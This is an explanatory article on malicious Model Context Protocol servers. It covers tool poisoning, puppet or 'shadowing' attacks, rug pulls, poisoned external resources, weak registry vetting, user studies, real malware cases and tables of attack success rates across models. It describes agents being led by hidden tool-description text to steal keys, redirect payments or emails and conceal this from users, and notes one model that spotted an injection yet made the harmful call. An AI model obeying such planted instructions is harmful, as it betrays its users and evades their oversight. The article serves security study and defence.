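# Malicious servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ecosystem

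## How MCP works and the four attacks a malicious server can make

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. It mainly serves AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry it out by calling tools. An agent can search the web, read files or move money through programs called MCP servers. Anyone can write and publish a server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 16,000 were publicly available by August 2025, and that the vast majority came from the community.

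Installing a server therefore often means running a stranger's program and letting a stranger's text reach the model. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could get a malicious server listed on the websites where users look for servers, whether people would install it, and whether it could then make an agent do harm. They sorted the possible attacks into four types. The security company Invariant Labs had described close versions of three of them in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, some weeks before the first version of Song and colleagues' paper.

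### Hosts, clients and servers

Before MCP, developers connected each AI application to each outside service by hand, writing separate authentication, data conversion and error handling every time (Hou, Zhao et al., 2025, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). With M model providers and N data sources, this can require M × N connectors. With a common protocol, each side implements the standard once, and any application can then use any server.

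The host is the application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains clients, each connected to exactly one server. A server offers tools (functions the model can execute), resources (data) or prompts (reusable templates). A local server runs on the user's computer, while a remote server runs on someone else's and the host reaches it over the network.

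The model receives each tool as a short definition. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, requires the definition to include a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool expects. Tools are "model-controlled" by design, meaning that the model decides which ones to call and when. The server uses the description to tell the model what a tool does and how to call it. This text matters much more than ordinary software documentation because the model bases its choice on it and cannot check it against the tool's code. Zhao and colleagues write that the model generally accepts such text as given.

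Users find servers on aggregator platforms, websites that list them for installation. Song and colleagues counted over 13,000 servers on MCP.so, over 7,000 on Smithery.ai and over 5,000 on Glama in June 2025.

### One request in nine steps

To locate the attacks, Song and colleagues follow a single request through the system. A user wants to send 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to a certain address on Base, a cheaper and faster network for such transfers. When nobody interferes, this happens:

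1. Configuration: the client reads the local settings, fetches the packages it needs from a package repository and starts the server.
2. Capability registration: the server sends the client descriptions of its tools, resources and prompts.
3. Task: the user types the request, with the amount and the address.
4. Prompt assembly: the client combines the request with the conversation so far and other session information, and submits the whole to the model.
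5. Planning: the model looks through the available tools, picks the one for transfers and fills in the amount and the address.
6. Tool invocation: the client turns the model's instruction into a protocol message, and the server checks it and runs the tool.
7. Third-party call: the tool calls the wallet's programming interface, which signs the transaction and sends it to the blockchain for confirmation.
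8. Returned result: the server processes the raw data and passes it to the model.
9. Summary: the model tells the user how the transfer went.

The user sees only steps 3 and 9, and perhaps a confirmation dialog before step 6, since the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Text from outside reaches the model at two points the user doesn't see, when the tool descriptions arrive at registration and when a call returns its result.

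### Prompt injection, and why MCP widens it

Both allow prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in some material and follows them as if the user had given them. The direct form, where a person types the manipulative text into the chat, was already familiar when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it, on a web page or in an email. In their tests, text on a web page that was invisible to the human reader could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They explained that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. A language model takes in both as text, so processing an untrusted document comes close to running an untrusted program.

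MCP makes the problem worse because a tool description is in the model's context from the start, whereas a web page enters it only when retrieved. Tool descriptions are also meant to contain instructions. According to the official guidance, server developers should include some usage rules, such as how long a stored shopping cart will last, so that the model can take them into account. A filter that removed everything phrased as an instruction would therefore remove a good deal of legitimate text too.

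Invariant Labs found that models receive the complete tool description, while users typically see a simplified version in the host's interface.

Connecting several servers to the same host creates another risk. Under the official MCP architecture, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another, and giving each server its own client supports this principle. But the host combines the context from all its clients for a single model, so a server that cannot read another server's data can still influence the model that uses that server's tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) connected this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none.

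The Model Context Protocol specification advises treating descriptions of tool behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the host.

In Song and colleagues' threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker operates or controls a malicious server and wants to steal data the agent can reach, make the agent act harmfully, disrupt it or use it as a foothold for further attacks. The trust boundary lies between client and server, and everything from a potentially malicious server counts as untrusted. The agent works as its designers intended. The attacks exploit its ordinary reliance on what servers send it, rather than a programming error that a patch could fix.

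### The four attacks

Song and colleagues assign each attack to the steps it interferes with, the step at which it takes effect and the place it comes from:

| Attack | Steps affected | Takes effect at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 2 registration, 4 prompt assembly | 6 tool invocation | The server |
| Puppet attack | 2 registration, 4 prompt assembly, 5 planning | 6 tool invocation | The server |
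| Rug pull | 1 configuration, 2 registration, 4 prompt assembly | 6 tool invocation | The server and the package repository |
| Malicious external resource | 7 third-party call, 8 returned result, then 4 and 5 again | 7 third-party call | A third-party resource |

In tool poisoning, which requires only one malicious server, the attacker hides instructions for the model in the server's tool description. They come after an accurate account of what the tool does. In the paper's example, the attacker uses a search tool's description to instruct the agent to first read a sensitive item, such as an API key (a secret string that gives access to an online service), and pass it to the tool as an extra input. The user requests and authorizes a search and gets results, but the attacker also receives the key.

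Invariant Labs carried out an attack of this kind against Cursor, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The agent read a private login key and a configuration file of a type that holds credentials for other servers, then sent both to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user could approve the call without seeing that it contained the stolen data.

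In a puppet attack, the attacker picks a widely used tool from a trusted server and writes a malicious server's description so that it changes how the agent handles the trusted one. This can work because both descriptions are in the model's context when it plans. In the paper's example, the malicious description contains an instruction to redirect all blockchain transfers to an address the attacker has chosen, presented as a privacy proxy. In the request above, the user would still type the right address at step 3, but the model would put the wrong one into the call at step 5, and the wallet server, whose code is sound, would carry out the transfer. Song and colleagues write that the attack requires coordination between two servers, but the trusted server's developer takes no part in it, and the user only has to have both servers installed.

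Their definition also covers a second variant, in which the agent secretly calls the malicious tool whenever it calls the trusted one. The redirection variant is probably harder to notice, because the malicious tool never has to run. Invariant Labs, which called it "shadowing", connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The interaction log showed the change only in the inputs of the tool call.

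In a rug pull, an attacker publishes a harmless server in a package repository, waits until users trust it, and then adds malicious instructions to the tool descriptions. The new text takes effect the next time a user's machine fetches the package and the agent calls the tool. MCP requires a server to register its capabilities but does not forbid changing them afterwards, and the current specification also allows the list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, but this offers limited protection because the attacker runs the server.

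Many local servers start through npx or uvx, commands that download a package and run it without a permanent installation. Both can reuse a cached copy, so a changed package arrives with the next fetch, which may not be the next launch. According to Astral's *Tools*, the documentation for uvx, the command takes the latest version on its first run and then reuses the cached copy unless the user requests another version or the cache is cleared or refreshed. The documentation of npm, the package manager behind npx, also describes a cache, and a code change by npm's developers shows that npx reuses its copy of a repository package when that copy matches the version the request resolves to. Song and colleagues therefore overstate the case somewhat when they argue that these launchers make rug pulls particularly effective because they pull a fresh copy each time and clean up afterwards.

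The launchers still help the attacker, because a user who hasn't fixed a version has in effect agreed in advance to whatever the publisher releases later. Server developers usually supply the configuration text that users copy into their host, and Zhao and colleagues note that this text can make the host fetch the newest package at every launch. They count the `-y` flag among such settings, but its documented effect in npx is to suppress the installation prompt, which removes one point at which a user might have noticed a problem. The operator of a remote server needs no launcher or package repository and can simply edit the description.

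In a malicious external resource attack, the server's code and descriptions are both clean. The tool fetches outside data, as a weather tool must, and the attacker has planted instructions in that data. The paper's example is a website with invisible malicious text. The tool queries the site at step 7 and receives the text with the result at step 8. The model then adds the text to its context and plans again, so the table lists steps 4 and 5 after 7 and 8. This second round of planning can trigger calls to other tools that the user never asked for. Inspecting the server would not reveal the attack, and a user who visited the website would probably miss the hidden text too.

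### How well the four categories hold

A rug pull differs from the other three attacks because it is defined by when the malicious text arrives. After that, the attack continues as tool poisoning or as a puppet attack, which is why Song and colleagues left rug pulls out of their tests on models. The category is still useful for defense, since a check at installation can catch a description that was poisoned from the beginning but not one that is changed later.

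The external-resource attack does not need a malicious server. In Song and colleagues' version, the attacker publishes both a clean-looking server and a poisoned page, but an honest server that reads the page would deliver the same text to the model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, lists documents, emails and tool outputs as carriers of malicious instructions. This is the indirect prompt injection of 2023 delivered through MCP, so removing every malicious server would not stop it.

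Text that a malicious server writes into its own results has no settled category. Song and colleagues count it as tool poisoning in their introduction, but their formal definition mentions only the tool description. The step numbers also don't always match where the harm occurs. In one of their test cases, a poisoned description makes the model report the price of ETH 10% too low. The table places this harm at tool invocation, but it appears well after that, in the summary at step 9.

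Song and colleagues' four attacks all work through text that the model reads, so the largest omission is ordinary malicious code. A local server is a program on the user's computer, and unless something restricts its permissions, it can read files, install a backdoor or mine cryptocurrency without involving a language model. Zhao and colleagues note that such code can run as soon as the server launches, before the user or the model has used it. Even the server that Song and colleagues uploaded to test the platforms' checks fits none of their four categories, because its malicious function (deliberately inert) was in the code, behind a harmless tool description.

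Zhao and colleagues avoid that gap by sorting attacks by the part of the server that carries them. Three of their twelve classes cover the server's metadata, configuration and start-up code, and the other nine cover the metadata, logic and output of tools, resources and prompts in turn. Several classes cover malicious code specifically, and the rug pull is a subtype of configuration abuse. But their threat model assumes that every party except the server is benign, so it excludes attacks in which an honest server passes on a poisoned web page.

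## Whether malicious servers get listed and installed

Song and colleagues tested listing on three real platforms and installation on an imitation one.

### The upload test

Song and colleagues built a server with a single tool that reported the current weather. The tool's name and description were harmless, but its code called a second function that stood in for the malicious part and did nothing. They stated in the README that the server simulated malicious behavior and explained how. The platforms could therefore have noticed the simulated behavior in either the code or the README.

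Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama all accepted the server without a warning. Smithery.ai displays a "scanned" label on servers that automated tools have inspected. Glama gives every server a security label, and it labeled this one "safe to use". MCP.so showed no security labels.

No platform objected to the README, although anyone who read it would have learned what the server was meant to imitate. This is stronger evidence of weak review than the platforms' acceptance of the code, because a scanner looks for operations such as reading private files or sending data to an unknown address, and this server did neither. Glama's label was literally true. The tool description was also clean, so the test doesn't show whether any platform would have caught tool poisoning or a puppet attack. Song and colleagues conclude that current audits cannot identify the attacks they propose, but a test with one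 inert server is not enough to establish that.

They also found that the platforms do not host the code. A developer mainly supplies a name and a GitHub address, and the platform links to the repository. A check at submission therefore covers only what the repository contained that day.

Someone else can also take over the address that a listing links to. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four registries that work mainly by linking, including MCP.so, and found 1,379 dead links. For 212 of them, the GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register its name, recreate the repository and inherit the listing. Another 304 accounts had changed their names. GitHub still redirected the old links, but a redirect ends if a stranger claims the old name and recreates the repository. On MCP.so, Li and Gao also found nine GitHub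 access tokens that server owners had pasted into public configuration examples. Five were still valid in July 2025, and each of these could have let an attacker rewrite an honest developer's server. When Li and Gao collected the data again, only one token remained, and it had expired.

### Vetting in 2026

Later evidence suggests that the platforms' checks remain weak. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the security company got a malicious test submission into nine of 11 MCP registries in 2026, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. In October, an OX researcher wrote in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that the company had analyzed 15,465 listed servers across five registries and found no review. The article adds that reviewing a repository would not be enough, because the operator of a remote server can run entirely different code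 from what is in the public repository. Six of the listed servers were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner of a domain would receive requests from every agent still configured to use its server.

OX sells security products and so has an incentive to emphasize the risks, but actual malware has reached public registries through the same gap. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, which makes a browser for companies, describes a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which imitated MCP servers or skills (packages that extend what an agent can do). Island found over 600 listings for these repositories on public registries. It names four registries, including two of the three that Song and colleagues had tested (Glama and MCP.so, but not Smithery.ai). One Glama page reproduced the attackers' installation instructions and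 the link to the malicious download.

Island could not determine whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had collected them automatically. The fakes were not especially subtle. One supposed connector to the data platform Databricks contained no MCP server, only a launcher, a program to run scripts and a disguised malicious script, so anyone who opened the download could have seen that something was wrong.

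### Whether people choose malicious servers

To study users, Song and colleagues built an imitation aggregator platform and recruited 20 people through university mailing lists, research institutes and recommendations from earlier participants. Most were researchers, students or developers. Six had a security role, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP. The platform offered 13 servers with descriptions, source code and configuration instructions, although the paper's introduction lists only 12, four malicious and eight benign. Each malicious server used one of the four attacks and looked legitimate apart from subtle signs.

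In the first task, participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent without knowing that any were malicious. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. One participant explained, "I focus more on the functional implementation of these servers."

The paper doesn't compare this 75% with a baseline, but choosing at random would give a similar figure. There are 286 ways to pick three servers from 13, and 84 of them contain only benign servers, so a random choice would include at least one malicious server 71% of the time (1 − 84/286). With 12 servers, the figure would be 75%. This calculation assumes that all the servers were equally attractive, which they probably were not. The tool-poisoning server, for instance, offered weather information, which is useful for planning a trip. Still, the participants did about as well as chance, showing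 neither an ability to avoid malicious servers nor a preference for them.

The 75% figure also comes from a site where nearly a third of the servers were malicious. That share is probably much lower on real platforms, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people install malicious servers from them.

For the second task, the researchers told the participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. One person found all four and eight found none. Nineteen said they had little confidence in their answers. The participants made 23 correct identifications in total, or 1.15 per person, while naming four servers at random would yield 4 × 4/13, or 1.23, on average. But the paper does not report how many servers each person named, or how many of those were benign. If the participants typically named only two, guessing would yield about 0.6 on average, and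 they did considerably better than that.

The overall average also combines two groups with very different results. In the paper's table, the six participants with a security role found an average of 2.2 malicious servers each, while the other 14 averaged 0.7. Expertise seems to help, though one of the six found none.

Fourteen participants mainly examined the source code, looking for file operations, outside communication and obfuscated code. This is a sensible way to find ordinary malware, but it can miss an attack that consists of a few sentences in a tool description. Three participants had a language model analyze the code. The models flagged suspicious functions in the tool-poisoning and external-resource servers but, according to one participant, classified the puppet attack's instructions as a legitimate description.

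In the third task, participants learned which four servers were malicious and had to explain how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four. Of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server, five correctly analyzed the tool-poisoning and puppet attacks, three correctly analyzed the external-resource attack, and one correctly analyzed the rug pull. The low figure for the rug pull is unsurprising because the server becomes malicious only later.

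The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal recommendations, so its percentages are not precise estimates for users in general. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse than the participants because they rely more on descriptions. That is plausible, but the participants may have been less careful than usual because they knew that the platform was simulated and the servers were not for real use, so a bad choice could not harm them.

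### Approval fatigue, badges and AI assistants

Once a server is installed, the host's confirmation dialog may be the user's last chance to stop a harmful call. In the interviews after the tasks, nine of the 20 participants said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. Five routinely let applications such as Cursor or Cline, a coding agent, run tools without asking. The participant who had found all four malicious servers would also "just approve everything by default" after a couple of checks. An agent can call dozens of tools within minutes, which makes careful reading tedious even for someone who knows what to look for.

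The dialogs and summaries don't always help even the users who read them. Li and Gao tested four hosts and found that all except Cline collapse the details of a tool call by default. When they tested an attack that redirected an email, the user saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent.

Sixteen participants in Song and colleagues' study thought that platforms should be security gatekeepers. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances increased their trust and made them less vigilant. An unreliable "safe to use" label may therefore be worse than none, because it replaces some of the user's caution without providing a real check.

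Users may also ask an AI assistant to find a server. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free server connecting to the retailer Walmart, and both recommended a malicious repository as the first choice or the best place to start. Island asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a skill instead. In one run, it recommended a benign repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative, including the attackers' instructions for clicking past a security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. These results come from a handful of prompts and don't establish a failure rate, but they show that letting a model choose does not reliably solve the problem that Song and colleagues' participants had.

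### How many listed servers are malicious

Estimates depend heavily on whether researchers count only malicious servers or also vulnerable ones. A malicious server is built to do harm, while a vulnerable server contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Both can lead to stolen data, but only counts of malicious servers show whether attackers are getting their own servers listed.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. They scanned those from the four link-based registries, which had 52,539 entries, and reported 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The 833 vulnerable servers are not malicious. In one of them, a tool executed its input as code, so anyone who controlled the input could run a program of their choice. Li and Gao checked 41 of the vulnerable servers by hand and confirmed the reported flaw in 37.

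Even the 18 show little sign of actual attacks. Most were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable project for teaching security. Five others directed the model to use another tool, and their developers apparently did not realize that a host might pick the wrong tool if two had the same name.

This suggests that crude tool poisoning was rare on these registries in mid-2025, but the scanner could miss a lot. It looked for labels that attract a model's attention and for variations on "ignore previous instruction", so it would have missed malicious instructions written like ordinary documentation. It also searched the code for exploitable mistakes rather than deliberate malware. A scan on one day cannot detect a later rug pull.

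VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) gives a much higher figure. The malware-scanning service's AI-based code analysis flagged nearly 8% of the repositories, or around 1,400, as potentially malicious. But VirusTotal cautions that developers can publish critical vulnerabilities without bad intentions, so the 8% is better read as the share of servers that deserve a closer look than as the share built by attackers.

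### Malicious servers in use

Even a small share of malicious servers can do damage if people install them. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected AI assistants to the email service Postmark. It worked as advertised and gained users. Then, in version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, the attacker added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

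The timing makes the postmark-mcp attack a rug pull, but the attacker changed the server's code rather than the tool description, so the attack worked even if the model behaved correctly. In Invariant Labs' email attack, the wrong recipient appeared in the tool call's inputs, where a user could see it. The postmark-mcp server added the extra recipient itself, so even a user who read every input would have had no reason to refuse the call. Staying on an earlier version would have prevented the harm, but using a model that better resists prompt injection would not have.

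The fake crypto-exchange servers that the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 resemble the four attacks even less. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers on GitHub that offered to check a trader's points and eligibility for token giveaways on the exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy one from GitHub and configure an agent to start it. On Windows, the server then installed one program that steals data and another that replaces any cryptocurrency address copied to the clipboard with one of the attackers' own.

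In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, at the first of Song and colleagues' nine steps. The attack used ordinary malicious code, with no hidden instructions for the model, and an approval dialog for a later tool call would have come too late.

The clipboard program contained 23 addresses, which had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, starting in February. This total doesn't measure victims' losses, and Apiiro published no victim count. Some of the money may not have come through the two MCP servers, because the operation had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

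The attackers manipulated GitHub's own search, so they did not need an aggregator platform. One of their repositories came up first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had written nearly all of the code changes to make the projects look active. Most of Song and colleagues' participants said they trusted these signs of popularity.

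Straiker, an AI security company, found a malicious copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, on legitimate MCP registries. According to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, the attackers first built a network of fake GitHub accounts that vouched for one another, and submitted the server only once the accounts looked established.

A familiar name can also help a malicious server get installed. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers are presumably honest, but the similar names make an impostor harder to spot. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes an npm package whose name closely resembled that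 of the official server for GitHub. The package sent information about the user's computer to an outside address during installation, before any host had started it.

Attackers have also tried the kind of attack that Song and colleagues had in mind. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarize text. Its tool descriptions were harmless at first, but after a few ordinary calls the server replaced them with instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. This was tool poisoning with the delayed change of a rug pull, but the malicious text was in the server from the start, so the attacker needed no update and staying on a fixed version would not have protected users. A short inspection would also have found nothing.

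The attacker tried to spread this server through 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's GitHub projects), all submitted within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. Most would have added the server to a project's configuration. When the security company Pillar reviewed the pull requests, the projects' maintainers had merged none of them; 19 were closed and four were still open.

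## How often the attacks work on models

Once a user has installed a malicious server, a text-based attack works only if the model follows the instructions in the text. Song and colleagues tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025 would do so. Other researchers have since tested many more models, including several released in 2026.

### Song and colleagues' test

Song and colleagues connected each model to their malicious servers through a widely used MCP client and ran three of the four attacks, leaving out rug pulls. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did something unauthorized or gave the user a wrong result. In the ETH price test, for example, the poisoned description contains the claim that lowering the price by 10% protects users from costly mistakes. The attack succeeds if the model presents the reduced figure as the current price, even though no data leaves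 the computer.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The refusal rate (RR) is the share in which the model explicitly declined because it saw malice or harm. They need not add up to 100%, because a model can also ignore the malicious text or fail at the task. Each cell below gives the ASR and then the RR, in percent:

| Model | Tool poisoning | Puppet attack | Malicious external resource | Average |
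|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 / 10.0 | 76.7 / 23.3 | 86.7 / 13.3 | 81.1 / 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 43.3 / 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 0324 | 86.7 / 3.3 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 93.3 / 3.3 | 83.3 / 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0 / 13.3 | 23.3 / 76.7 | 53.3 / 13.3 | 28.9 / 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 / 3.3 | 90.0 / 10.0 | 90.0 / 10.0 | 92.2 / 7.8 |
| Average | 64.0 / 8.0 | 52.0 / 48.0 | 81.3 / 11.3 | 65.8 / 22.4 |

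The attacks clearly worked on most of these models, but the individual success rates are imprecise. The paper mentions both 30 attempts per attack and 10 repetitions per model. All the rates for single attacks are multiples of 1/30, so each attack seems to have been tried 30 times on each model. The 46.7% success rate of tool poisoning against GPT-4o would then be 14 successes in 30 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 64%. If many of the trials repeated the same scenario, the uncertainty about tool poisoning in general is even greater.

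Malicious external resources had the highest average attack success rate (ASR), about 17 and 29 percentage points above the other two. Song and colleagues report these gaps as 27% and 56%, which are relative differences.

The low average for puppet attacks comes mostly from GPT-4o, which refused all 30. Against the other four models, puppet attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average, close to the 68% for tool poisoning against the same models, so the table gives little reason to think puppet attacks are generally harder to carry out.

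Song and colleagues attribute Llama's low ASR mainly to its poor use of tools rather than to recognizing the attacks. The tool-poisoning results fit this explanation, since 77% of Llama's trials were neither successes nor refusals. But for puppet attacks, the ASR and RR add up to 100% for every model, and Llama's reported RR is 77%. Either Llama recognized puppet attacks far better than the other two kinds, or the researchers recorded every failed puppet attack as a refusal. The second possibility fits their explanation better and would mean that the average RR of 22.4% is too high. Without the puppet attacks, the average is just under 10%.

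### More models and real servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions on a larger scale. Its 1,348 test cases, built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, each paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The model received the poisoned description alongside those of the server's legitimate tools, and the researchers recorded which tools it tried to call. The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

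Wang and colleagues call these attacks tool poisoning, but most fit Song and colleagues' definition of a puppet attack, because a legitimate tool does the harm and the poisoned tool never runs. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool, since the attack was then no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analyzed, so the ASR understates how often the descriptions influenced the models.

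The most successful attacks altered a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and worked 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool worked 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when it did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for the model to detect because the call otherwise matches the request.

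Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR was 34.3% in this test, less than half its 76.7% for puppet attacks in Song and colleagues' test. The wording of the attacks probably explains part of the gap. When Wang and colleagues added an emphatic label to the malicious instructions, the average ASR rose by two percentage points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR on the altered-detail attacks fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. They also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the instructions written for MCPTox. An ASR therefore depends on the attacks as much as on the model, and a low one may only mean that the attacks were badly suited to the model.

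### Checking that the harmful call ran

MCPTox recorded what the model tried to do, but a harmful tool call does nothing until the surrounding software runs it. That software often includes a framework, a library such as LangChain that developers use to build agents. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether frameworks offer any protection and whether the calls were carried out. In July 2026, they ran all 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks. One of the 12 was a direct connection through OpenAI's programming interface, included for comparison.

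In each run, the agent had a legitimate server with tools for reading files and sending web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The attacker's address belonged to a server that the researchers ran and that logged every incoming request. They counted a run as vulnerable if the log showed a request, or if the agent sent a tool call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, or that read a planted file.

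Leaving out errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 runs were vulnerable, or 22.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli sorted them by the strength of the evidence:

- In 255 runs (12.1% of the vulnerable ones), the secret arrived at the attacker's address.
- In 487 (23.0%), a request arrived but did not contain the secret.
- In 1,371 (64.9%), the agent sent off a harmful call, but nothing reached the address.

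Confirmed theft of the secret occurred in only 2.8% of all evaluated runs, but this figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last group, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would control that server and already have whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs in the group, the agent only read a planted file, so no data had left the computer.

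The results changed little in a second full run of the experiment. The overall attack success rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations received the same verdict. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

The choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than the choice of framework did. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. No framework had an intentional defense against poisoned descriptions. AG2 (4.6%) and Pydantic AI (16.6%) had lower rates by accident. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls, and Pydantic AI rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. The framework with the highest rate, smolagents (34.4%), presents tools to the model as pieces of code. Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses safety training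 based on ordinary tool definitions.

The nine similar frameworks are probably less alike in practice. Four of the frameworks would have failed or dropped a tool when two tools had the same name, so Shaikh and Montaruli added code that kept the malicious one. Without that code, some of these frameworks might have blocked the same scenarios as Pydantic AI. The averages also hide differences for particular models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, whose ASR varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks.

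Song and colleagues' 66% and the 22.9% come from tests with different attacks, models and definitions of success, so the drop does not show progress. In the first test, a model that reported a false ETH price would count as a success for the attacker, but the second test did not measure that kind of harm. Comparisons between models within one test are more informative.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

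Song and colleagues concluded that models that are better at using tools tend to be more vulnerable. The three models with an average ASR above 80% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did well on a public ranking of tool use. This is plausible, because an attack succeeds only if the model both accepts the malicious instruction and carries it out, and mistakes in using tools can make the attack fail.

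But the sample has only five models, and the two low scorers scored low for different reasons. Llama was bad at using tools, while GPT-4o's average was low largely because it refused every puppet attack.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with more models. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's ASR from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the larger Qwen3 models also became more vulnerable. Their evidence about the effect of model size is weaker. They point out that the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but ASR didn't rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters, 27.1% at 14 billion, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion.

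Shaikh and Montaruli's results count against the claim that greater capability always makes models more vulnerable. The newer Anthropic models, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, had ASRs of 0.4%, 1.5% and 1.9%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had 12.5% and 14.5%.

Newer or larger models are not always safer. Mistral Large 2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.6%, while the newer Mistral Large 3 had 43.7%, more than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B (34.3%). Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the main factor is probably how much each company invests in alignment, meaning training a model to resist harmful instructions. However, they did not measure that investment, and they note that newer models may have been trained on similar attacks, since the scenarios came from published techniques.

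Some low ASRs may still reflect weak tool use. DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of 70.9% in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. They did not measure how well the models completed the same tasks without an attack, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks or struggled to use the tools. There is better evidence that Opus 4.8 resisted, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

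Fable 5's 0.4% rate represents two successful attacks in 465 runs. The researchers excluded at least 68 other runs as errors because the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Counting them as successful defenses would still give a rate of 0.4%.

Capability seems to matter most among the least capable models, which can be too poor at using tools to carry out an attack. Among models that use tools well, the differences between companies suggest that training matters more than capability.

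### Why products differ more than frameworks

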